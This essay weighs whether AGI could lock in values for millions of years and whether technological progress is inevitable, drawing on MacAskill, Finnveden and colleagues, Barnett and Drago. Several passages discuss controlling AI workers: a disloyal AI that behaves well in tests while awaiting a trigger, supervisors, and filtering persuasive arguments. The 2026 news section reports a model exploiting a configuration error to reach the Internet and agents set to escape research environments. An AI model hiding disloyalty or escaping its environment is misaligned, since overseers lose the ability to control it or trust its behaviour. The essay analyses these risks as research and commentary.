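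Brown is also more cautious than some people who cite him. He denies that abolition was inevitable, but says he isn't calling it unlikely or highly contingent. He thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the most important English campaigner, had died of smallpox at six. He adds that nobody can know what would have happened. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes MacAskill making a similarly modest claim, that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

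There is fairly good evidence that in 1787 slavery was not about to collapse for economic reasons. The evidence that it would have survived until now is much weaker, because a profitable institution can become unprofitable later. If slavery would have ended in 1950 anyway, the people who ended it earlier spared several generations enormous suffering, but the world in the year 3000 might look much the same either way. The case for lasting effects therefore needs a reason to think that the effects of future choices will last longer than those of past ones.

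### How AGI could preserve values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give such a reason in *AGI and Lock-In*, the source of the five claims about the long run. They think institutions run by AGI could competently pursue a wide variety of values for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

The institution must first store its values without losing any detail. Writing preserves too little. The Bible still influences the world, but nobody can ask its writers about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind, either an emulated human or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and consult it about new situations. The stored values could be as specific as a ban on certain weapons or reverence for one religion, or as flexible as a rule that all important decisions must be democratic.

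Digital storage makes accidental changes extremely unlikely, because a machine can compare several copies and restore each bit to the majority value. If each copy of a bit has a probability p of flipping between checks, and there are 2m + 1 copies, the probability that the majority is wrong is approximately

P(error) ≈ C(2m + 1, m + 1) × p^(m+1)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose an institution stores 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, and checks them once a year, and each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks.

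| Copies | Chance of error per bit per year | Expected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10 million |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 35 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.00013 |

With nine copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years is about 1 in 8,000. More efficient codes need less space. The same approach works for computation, where several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so squaring the length of a calculation doubles the extra hardware per operation.

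These figures assume that errors are independent, but an earthquake can damage everything in a data centre at once. The institution would therefore also need to keep copies far apart, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Stored values have no effect unless somebody acts on them. Human staff always have other wishes, such as safety or status, and may stop supporting the institution's aims. An institution staffed by AI would need systems that shared its goals, and nobody yet knows how to build these reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think its founders would face an easier version of this alignment problem than the one AI developers usually discuss. The systems would need only human-level ability. They could be slow and expensive, since an institution with enough power could ban faster rivals. Their goals also wouldn't have to match the founders'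 exactly, because a founder who feared what many generations of successors might do could prefer one imperfect transfer of power to a long series of them.

### Checking for changed values

Error correction prevents faulty storage, but an AI's values could also change while it is working perfectly. It has to learn about the world, and what it learns could change its values if they are not separate from the rest of its thinking. Similarly, a healthy human official who spends thirty years negotiating with a rival may come to sympathise with that rival.

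The institution could respond by consulting fresh copies of the original AI, unchanged by later experience, whenever it faced a new or important decision. It would tell them only what they needed to know. It could also give several copies the same facts in different orders. If their answers depended on the order, something irrelevant had influenced them. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

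Running fresh copies for every task would be impractical, because long projects require workers to remember what they have already done. Workers doing routine tasks could return to a tested state after each job. Those that needed long experience would work under supervisors that had seen less of the material and could veto dangerous plans. Several workers with slightly different backgrounds could also vote on decisions, which would cancel out random changes in their values but not a change they all shared.

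Supervisors could test workers in simulated crises too. But a disloyal AI might behave well in every test while waiting for a signal that the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody had factorised. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting a system's internal computations as well as its behaviour. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could make its AI sufficiently transparent.

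If these methods failed, the institution could avoid whatever caused the trouble by forbidding certain lines of philosophical inquiry, or by halting technological and social change. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate. They also warn that resetting and testing minds could seriously harm the minds if they were sentient. This is a reason not to build such an institution, but founders who didn't care about the harm could still build one.

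### Defence against disruption

Finally, the institution has to survive. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years would be 37%. But an AI civilisation would be immune to biological diseases, and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked the sun for several years. If this made it ten times safer, its chance of surviving a million years would rise to 90%.

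Human or AI opponents would be a greater threat. For this part of the argument, Finnveden and colleagues assume the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then produce loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. These systems would do all the essential work, so humans couldn't harm the institution by going on strike, and opponents would have to attack it.

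In an extreme case, the institution could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people continuously would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, it would cost $7 trillion a year. Such complete surveillance would probably be unnecessary, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons powerful enough to threaten it or from leaving to found a rival civilisation. An alien civilisation could still disrupt it, but Finnveden and colleagues do not expect to see one for billions of years.

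They regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid, but are less certain that AI could keep the intended goals. Setting aside the threat from aliens, they think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely to be possible than not.

### Would anyone do it?

All of this concerns feasibility, and Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly how likely people are to build such an institution. One of their arguments is that a civilisation with a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will almost certainly enter one if it lasts long enough. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after 1,000 years and 99.995% after 10,000. But if the chance halved every century, perhaps because people learned to avoid permanent commitments, the probability of ever entering one would be about 13.5%.

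Other motives are more practical. Many groups might want a permanent ban on using any weapon that could end civilisation. Rival states could jointly build AI to enforce a compromise, much like the treaty-enforcing robots that Assadi considers. If AI made political change much faster, rulers might need extra stability to stay safe even within their own lifetimes. Once they had paid for the courts, inspectors and armed forces this required, making the system last a hundred times longer might cost little more.

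People could also preserve something fairly flexible, such as a constitution that permanently guarantees elections but leaves every other law open to change. This might be better than either a permanent dictatorship or a future in which a dictator could always take over.

### Other ways for values to last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds several mechanisms that could work alone or together. One is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also extend biological lives indefinitely, so the people who hold power when AGI arrives could still hold it thousands of years later.

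Even rulers who expected to die could choose what their successors would value. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has designed. A dictator could create citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and would then have little need to watch them. Democracies could entrench their values in the same way without intending to. If moral progress depends partly on young people rejecting their parents' opinions, it might stop if parents could choose their children's opinions.

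People might also modify themselves. A believer could remove his capacity to doubt, or a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irreversible. Some preferences would last because the people who have them would want to keep them. For example, someone who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no reason to reverse the change later.

MacAskill's remaining mechanisms would reduce disruption from outside. At technological maturity, no new invention could upset the balance of power. A hegemon, a state or alliance that dominates the rest, would face no serious rival. It might later give up power or reflect carefully on its values, but he thinks a world dictator would probably do neither. Dictators face little pressure to justify their opinions, and people who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

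If star systems stay much easier to defend than to conquer, many independent powers could survive instead of one, and whoever first receives a system can keep it. The rule for dividing the systems would therefore matter for a very long time. "Finders keepers" would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Groups could still trade their stars, but the outcome would depend heavily on what each had at the start.

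None of these technologies would have to be perfect at first. MacAskill imagines a world government that can keep itself in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government would need 27 such stages to last a billion years. If each had a 95% chance of success, it would have only a 25% chance of completing all 27. If the chance of failure started at 5% and halved at every stage, it would have a 90% chance. To be likely to last that long, the government would therefore have to become more secure as it extended its rule.

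Because of this process, the decisive event could happen well before anyone can build a permanent institution. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have influenced the very long run. They will have done so if the United States leads the development of superintelligence and then entrenches a version of its constitution's liberal values.

### How much could be settled this century?

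MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. If V is the value of the future and X is everything that happens by 2100, then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | X)] + Var(E[V | X])

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will remain, on average, once X is known. The second is the uncertainty that the century's events will resolve. MacAskill estimates that the second term is about a third of the total.

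For example, suppose the century ends in one of two equally likely ways. The future's average value is 60 after one and 40 after the other, so the variance between the two averages is 100. If the remaining variance in each case is 200, the total variance falls by a third, from 300 before the century's events to 200 after them. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, falls by only 18%. Most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100, even though the century had mattered a great deal.

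MacAskill expects most of the reduction to come from events other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. He presents the figure as his own view and gives no calculation for it. It rests on four judgements: AGI will probably arrive this century, it will probably cause explosive technological progress, this will tend to concentrate power, and those who gain power will try to keep it. For the first, he cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. The last has plenty of historical support, since rulers have repeatedly purged their opponents, but people who try to keep power may still lose it. Someone who made slightly different judgements could reach a tenth or a half, so the estimate is best read as showing how important he thinks the century is.

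### Will the effects wash out?

A common objection is that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over long periods, as later events overwhelm them. People who raise this objection often treat extinction as an exception because it is permanent.

MacAskill replies that extinction is less exceptional than it seems. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here rather than whether anyone does. The same applies to preventing an AI takeover, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who considers such a takeover a lasting disaster already believes that an event this century can change the quality of a civilisation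 far into the future. They would need a special reason to deny that a permanent dictatorship could do so too.

A small chance of a permanent effect can also outweigh a much more certain temporary one. Suppose a reform does one unit of good in its first year and its effect halves every century. Its total effect is about 144 units. If it also had a 1% chance of producing one unit a year for a million years, that chance would be worth 10,000 units. The temporary effect would matter more only if that chance were below about 0.014%.

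But the calculation assumes that the lasting effect would be good. If it were equally likely to be good or bad, its expected value would be zero however long it lasted. MacAskill accepts this and limits his argument to effects whose value we can partly predict. His extreme examples are the easiest to judge, since few people would want a sadist to rule forever. It is much harder to say which of two ordinary constitutions would produce a better world in a million years. Brown doubts whether we can know what would have happened without a particular person or event, and that doubt applies even more strongly here.

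### Why past instability may not continue

Rulers have often tried to create something permanent and failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and built monuments meant to last forever, but Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion after his death.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of change could disappear. A world government would have no foreign rivals to invade it or show its people an attractive alternative. AI systems need not die, so power need not pass to successors who disagree with them. New technology favours new values, as farming favoured hierarchy, but a coalition that was already dominant could adopt useful inventions before its opponents gained from them. Soldiers that shared the government's goals would have no reason to join a rebellion.

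These replies depend on one another. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality would help them little without a loyal army. But the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Ageing may therefore matter more for a regime's values than for how long one ruler stays in power.

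MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. The comparison illustrates how a long period of change can end in stability, but it isn't evidence that history will end that way. The ball settles because friction slows it down. For values to settle, rivals, ageing, invention and disloyalty would all have to be removed, because any one of them could keep values changing.

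### Could a locked-in institution still fail?

Alignment might never work well enough, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that humans would then be unlikely to remain in charge of an ordinary, changing world. If companies and states kept building more capable AI without solving alignment, AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in control. This would still be a lasting consequence of early choices, though not necessarily a stable one, since an AI that couldn't control its successors might lose influence as its makers did.

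A subtle mistake could be more dangerous than an obvious failure. If the original AI misunderstood its founders, every copy would share the misunderstanding. The checks designed to prevent changes in values would also prevent corrections, unless the founders had given somebody the authority to make them.

A harder problem is that an institution's AI systems might encounter an argument that persuades them to abandon their original values. A supervisor that hears the full argument could be persuaded too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using supervisors that see only a fair summary, or that watch for signs of changing goals without reading the argument. If many copies of an AI system abandoned their values after hearing the argument, the institution could train simple systems to recognise it and keep it from everyone else.

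This would probably block some bad arguments, but it would also block good ones. Suppose a stored mind from 1700 considered slavery acceptable, and its later copies became abolitionists after reading the testimony of enslaved people. A less informed copy might conclude that the testimony had corrupted them. Telling corruption from learning sometimes requires examining the reasons for a change of mind, which the institution is trying to avoid. Finnveden and colleagues accept that institutions willing to follow philosophical arguments to any conclusion might all converge on similar behaviour, in which case only those that refused could preserve a wide variety of values.

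Distance is another difficulty, because settlements in other galaxies couldn't consult a central authority. Finnveden and colleagues answer that each expedition could carry the same values and the same methods for preserving them. If two settlements developed different practices and later met, they could resolve their differences by a procedure fixed before they left. An institution that wanted only to outlive the Earth could avoid most of this difficulty by settling a few neighbouring stars, where messages take only years to arrive.

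The copying would have to be very reliable. If settlers crossed the galaxy in 10,000 steps, as in the earlier example of selection among colonists, the chance of their values changing at each step would have to be below about one in a million to keep the total risk along one route under 1%. With many routes, the values of a few settlements would probably change anyway. Those settlements would matter little if the others could defend themselves, but they might take over if they could conquer their neighbours or reach empty stars faster.

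Early choices could have a lasting effect even if civilisation diverged completely. If a hundred groups left in different directions and could never again coordinate, no later government could unite them. Finnveden and colleagues count this as lock-in too, because the decision to let everyone leave would have permanently ruled out a single common future.

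## Whether societies can refuse or redirect a powerful technology

To preserve its values for millions of years, an institution would need AI that nobody has built yet, so one early choice might be whether to build it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, deny that anyone has this choice. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already roughly fixed the course of civilisation. In their view, humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever people decide, and attempts to change course will only cause delay.

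On one account, each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, until someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and if the result gives its users a large advantage, competitors have to adopt it or fall behind. On this view, AI that replaces workers will eventually be more useful than AI that assists them, just as cleaning robots are more useful than vacuum cleaners that each need a person to operate them. Full automation will therefore come, and people can choose only whether to hasten it.

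The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. They would benefit if engineers believed them, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully but not to think they are wrong.

### Simultaneous inventions

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. Barnett and colleagues quote another sociologist, Robert Merton, who regarded multiple discovery as the normal pattern in science and single discoveries as the ones that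 needed explaining.

These cases are good evidence that most inventions don't depend on one person. If Bell had died in 1875, people would probably still have had telephones by 1880. But Bell and Gray lived in the same country, knew the same science and hoped to sell to the same telegraph companies. Their near-tie is weak evidence of what a society with different science or customers would have invented.

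A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out inventions that only one person made and those that nobody made. Suppose 1,000 ideas are ready to be discovered, and 1,000 researchers each find one at random. On average, 368 of the ideas will have no discoverer, 368 will have one, and 264 will have two or more. A historian could fill a long list with those 264, even though chance alone decided which ideas anyone found. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a model like this in 1963 and found that it fitted Merton's counts fairly well. Merton thought that many apparently unique discoveries would have been made by others too if those researchers hadn't heard the news and turned to something else.

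If the search continues, the model supports part of the thesis, because nearly all the ideas are eventually discovered. After five rounds of 1,000 finds each, only about 7 of the 1,000 ideas would remain undiscovered. The order of discovery in the model is random, while real inventions have prerequisites that rule out many orders. Still, simultaneous discovery could be as common as it is even if the order were not fixed.

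The most recent example in the essay is GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that several decisions made this possible sooner than the market would have. Google published the design of the transformer when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and later released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Without these decisions, another company might have trained a similar model a year later or ten years later, and we can't tell which from a single case.

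### Similar technologies in isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both nevertheless had irrigation, terraced fields, cities laid out in grids, money, dyed cotton, stone monuments, tax officials, nobles and a monarch. This is better evidence than simultaneous invention, because neither society could have learned these things from the other. Their list also includes the number zero, which fits less well because the Spanish learned it from the Arab world, which got it from India.

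Similarities mean little unless we also count the differences. The Aztecs had no iron tools, guns, ocean-going ships or carts, and by 1519 Eurasians had been using carts for about 5,000 years. Drago emphasises the lack of carts. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys, and the Maya built a causeway more than 60 miles long, yet nobody there seems to have used wheels for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry goods on their backs. However, Inca roads often climbed mountains by steps, where carts would have been useless.

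Local conditions may well explain the missing carts. A determinist could welcome this explanation, since it leaves nothing to choice or luck. But it also means that two societies can have the same prerequisites for an invention and reach different results.

Drago adds that some inventions disappeared. Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until about the fourteenth century AD. People also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These gaps eventually closed, and Mexico City got wheels from Spain, but the spread of an invention is evidence that it is useful, not that every society would have made it.

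A fairer test would start from a list of technologies chosen without looking at the results, then count how many each isolated society invented and in what order. Farming, pottery and weaving would appear repeatedly, while iron smelting and the cart would be missing in the Americas. Broad solutions to common problems therefore seem to recur, but even very important technologies can appear thousands of years apart in different societies.

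### Failed bans

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of governments that tried to control a technology and failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given the government access to private messages. Encryption software spread over the Internet anyway, and the policy collapsed within five years.

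In all three cases, a few governments tried to contain something that already existed, that people could copy cheaply and that many foreigners were free to use. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether governments acting together could prevent an invention, especially one that requires enormous facilities. Unlike encryption software, which a programmer can write on a laptop, the best AI models are trained in data centres that cost billions of dollars and are visible from space.

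Failed bans are also easier to notice than successful ones. If a government stops an idea early, there may be no product, no smugglers and no famous inventor to write about. Suppose governments had seriously tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 60. If historians noticed nine in ten of the failures but only one in ten of the successes, they would know of 36 failures and 6 successes. They would conclude that bans fail 86% of the time, when the true rate was 40%.

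Whether a ban has failed also depends on what it was for and how long it had to last. Censors didn't stop Protestantism in Germany, but they helped keep Spain and Italy Catholic. The first Ottoman press to print books in Turkish opened in the 1720s, more than 270 years after Gutenberg's, and historians disagree about how much official bans contributed to the delay. The delay may be short on the scale of civilisation, but it left about ten generations of Ottoman readers without printed books in their language.

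### Substitutes and slow pay-offs

Societies have effectively resisted both nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues argue that people could restrict nuclear power without losing much because coal, gas and hydroelectricity provide electricity at a similar price. Cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. By contrast, nuclear weapons are far more powerful than any conventional weapon, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. If so, societies can refuse only technologies that have good substitutes or are slow to bring benefits.

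Nuclear weapons fit the rule only in part. Nine countries have them, but many more could have built them. Japan and Germany rely on American protection, which a defender of the rule could count as a substitute. South Africa is harder to explain, because it built six bombs and then dismantled them. The defender might say that its leaders no longer expected an attack, so the bombs had stopped being an advantage.

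Which weapons states build, and whether they use them, has varied more than the rule suggests. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that in 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed a hydrogen bomb salted with cobalt and thought that a small number could make the world uninhabitable. As far as anyone knows, no state has built one. No state has used nuclear weapons in war in the 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though Nielsen says that on at least two occasions a single person's decision prevented a full-scale exchange. Someone was probably going to build a bomb once physicists had discovered fission, but it seems to have been much less certain that cities would survive the decades that followed.

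The rule correctly implies that countries could refuse nuclear power, but it doesn't predict which ones would. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

The rule also assumes that the available substitutes are fixed, although people can create new ones. Drago points out that for a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors then paid for wind and solar power before either could compete, and both became much cheaper as production grew. Suppose the cost of solar power falls by 20% each time the total number of panels ever made doubles, and the cost of coal power stays the same. If solar power starts at twice the cost of coal power, it will catch up after just over three doublings, when the world has made about nine times as many panels. It will never catch up if nobody buys panels at the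 higher price. A subsidy can therefore change which technology wins, and a country that seems unable to give up a technology today may be able to do so in thirty years.

### What would refute the rule?

Drago calls the thesis unfalsifiable. Its defenders can say that a technology's advantage was decisive if societies adopt it, and that it wasn't if they refuse it. The South African example shows how easily defenders can do this.

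Barnett and colleagues could avoid the problem by saying in advance how large an advantage counts as overwhelming, how soon it must arrive, and what counts as a substitute. For example, they might predict that if a technology, and nothing else, would let a country's economy grow at least five percentage points faster within ten years, at least one country able to build it will do so within 20 years. A single technology that met these conditions, but that every capable country turned down for 20 years, would refute the prediction. AI that could do almost all human work would meet the conditions if any technology would. It may be the best test of the rule so far, so Barnett and colleagues can't also use its arrival as a premise.

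A technology is also harder to refuse when more actors are capable of developing it. If each has a 10% chance of going ahead in some period, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three actors and 99.5% with fifty. Real states don't decide independently, because one state's programme frightens others into starting their own. Scarce inputs are important because they limit the number of capable actors. Nielsen reports that at least two people have worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons. The main obstacle is fissile material, which the nuclear states control fairly well. Advanced chips might be a similar obstacle for AI as long as only a few companies can make them.

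### Steering what nobody can stop

Even if a technology is inevitable, people may still be able to influence what they invent before it. Drago supports differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He notes that people can build better protective technologies without first building more dangerous ones.

Even when technologies have prerequisites, societies can have room to influence which arrives first. Suppose a means of attack and a defence against it each require five inventions, made in a fixed order. The two sets can still be interleaved in 252 ways, and in half of them the defence is ready first. If the attack came ten years before the defence, with a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of those years, the total risk would be almost 10%. If the defence came first, the risk might be close to zero.

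Drago cites the Apollo programme as an example of deliberate steering. The American government paid for a moon landing long before any market would have, which gave the makers of integrated circuits a stable early customer. For AI, he recommends tools that help people do their work rather than replace them, powerful systems for narrow purposes such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and models that each serve one person. He thinks people should develop these now, while workers still earn enough to be important customers. Drago has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models for individuals.

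These tools would have to stay competitive, and Drago admits that he can't guarantee it. Suppose a cleaner needs $30 a day to live, and a robot that does the same work costs $10 a day. To be cheaper than the robot, the cleaner would need a tool that more than tripled their output and that the robot couldn't use. Subsidies for human labour might have to last for as long as people wanted jobs, unlike subsidies for solar power, which could end once it became cheap. Steering towards AI that assists people therefore looks feasible for some years, but much harder to sustain in the long run.

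Drago also argues that people who really believed automation was inevitable would not need to recruit engineers for it. But someone can consistently believe that a cure for cancer is certain to come and still work hard to bring it sooner. Barnett and colleagues give this kind of reason when they say that automation could bring medicines that greatly extend the lives of people now alive. They then have to accept that the timing can change and matters a great deal. If automation arriving five years earlier could save millions of lives, a five-year delay might also save many, provided people used the time to make the technology safer.

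*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply sympathetic to technological determinism, adds that different routes to the same outcome can have very different consequences. Britain was probably going to lose its empire, because it was too small to govern distant countries forever. The United States won independence by war, Canada and Australia gained it gradually, and India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. How each country became independent still affects its borders, laws and relations with its neighbours.

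### Why experts disagree

Engineers who know the same facts about AI often disagree about whether it will transform society. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this disagreement comes mostly from differing views of history and philosophy. They identify three questions that technical knowledge doesn't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside living things and whether we would recognise it; how far ahead anyone can usefully predict; and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall.

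Forecasters have trusted their curves too much, whether they expected growth to accelerate or level off. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and concluded the pace of progress would approach infinity by 2025. A century later, the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks most growth levels off in an S-shaped curve, fitted one to Internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

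Surveys of experts don't necessarily solve this problem. Fisher and Severini note that in the surveys Nick Bostrom used to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, most respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run. People who doubt that the question makes sense are less likely to attend such conferences or to answer. The method of selection therefore favours one conclusion, as it does in the list of simultaneous inventions.

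They may go too far in treating the disagreement as philosophical, because evidence can bear on at least the question about progress. They cite a study which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the world has to increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. In contrast, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. This estimate covers only one company over one year, but evidence of this kind could eventually settle the question.

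Fisher and Severini also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about. Suppose a company values its position at 10 if it and its rival both slow down, at 0 if it slows down alone, and at 4 if it races, whatever its rival does. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is less than 60% likely to race, and race if it thinks the chance is higher. Two such companies could both race just because each has read that the other is bound to. But if racing were worth 12 to the company, it would race whatever it believed about its rival, and persuading it that AGI was not inevitable would not change its decision. Whether the belief matters in practice depends on which of these situations AI companies are in.

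### Restraint in AI during 2026

Leading AI companies held back several times in 2026. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the Internet. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company used the pause to let teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

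OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). OpenAI never released that version, but it released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

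On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

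So far, these are delays rather than refusals. OpenAI withheld one version of a model and then released a better one. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and released new models ten days before it listed its shares. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology or regulate its use, so nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts their rule.

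The restraint was also voluntary and hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. But it adds that the company had already disclosed the delay in its share offering documents, where a false statement would carry legal risks, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. That accord is voluntary too, and it covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit the pace of development.

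Short delays can still matter when progress is fast. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. If AI now improves twice as fast as it did a year ago, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. During the delay, Anthropic moved engineers to safety work and repaired thousands of security weaknesses. This is some evidence for Drago's view that people can influence the timing and design of a technology they don't intend to give up.

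OpenAI has come closest to describing a refusal. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that on 30 November the company proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety techniques improved. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future by building it. We will learn whether OpenAI would keep this commitment only if it concludes that building superintelligence would mean losing that control while a rival is about to go ahead.

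### Would rivals simply continue?

The most common argument against holding back a technology is that someone else will go ahead with it. This usually assumes that a rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions that assumption. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't draw on American work. They train their models on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and learn from published research, leaks and spying.

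If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. A limit on American computing power would reduce the United States' lead, though according to ChinaTalk it would probably not eliminate it. These estimates are uncertain and concern slowdowns of months. A country that is behind can't overtake the leader by copying, but it can by doing its own research, and a slowdown of years would give it more time to do so.

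Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk of advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is far shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticises Anthropic on different grounds, arguing that its own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race.

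Lifland seems right that a lead of several months isn't long enough to allow a delay of several years. Societies could refuse a technology that offers a large, immediate advantage only if something protected them from competition, such as a world government or a treaty that its members can enforce. People called for such a treaty in 2026, but there is no record that one was made.

### A fixed order or a common end state

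Barnett and colleagues claim both that people will invent much the same things and that they will do so in much the same order. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that sustained effort eventually yields every important basic capability. This supports only the first claim, since it is compatible with all 252 possible orders in which the attack and defence technologies could arrive.

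Nielsen seems at first to reject even a common end state. He accepts that progress may be close to determined for simple technologies, but says that the number of possible designs grows so quickly that people will invent almost none of them. With 100 components, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. Trying them all at a million a day would take over 47,000 years.

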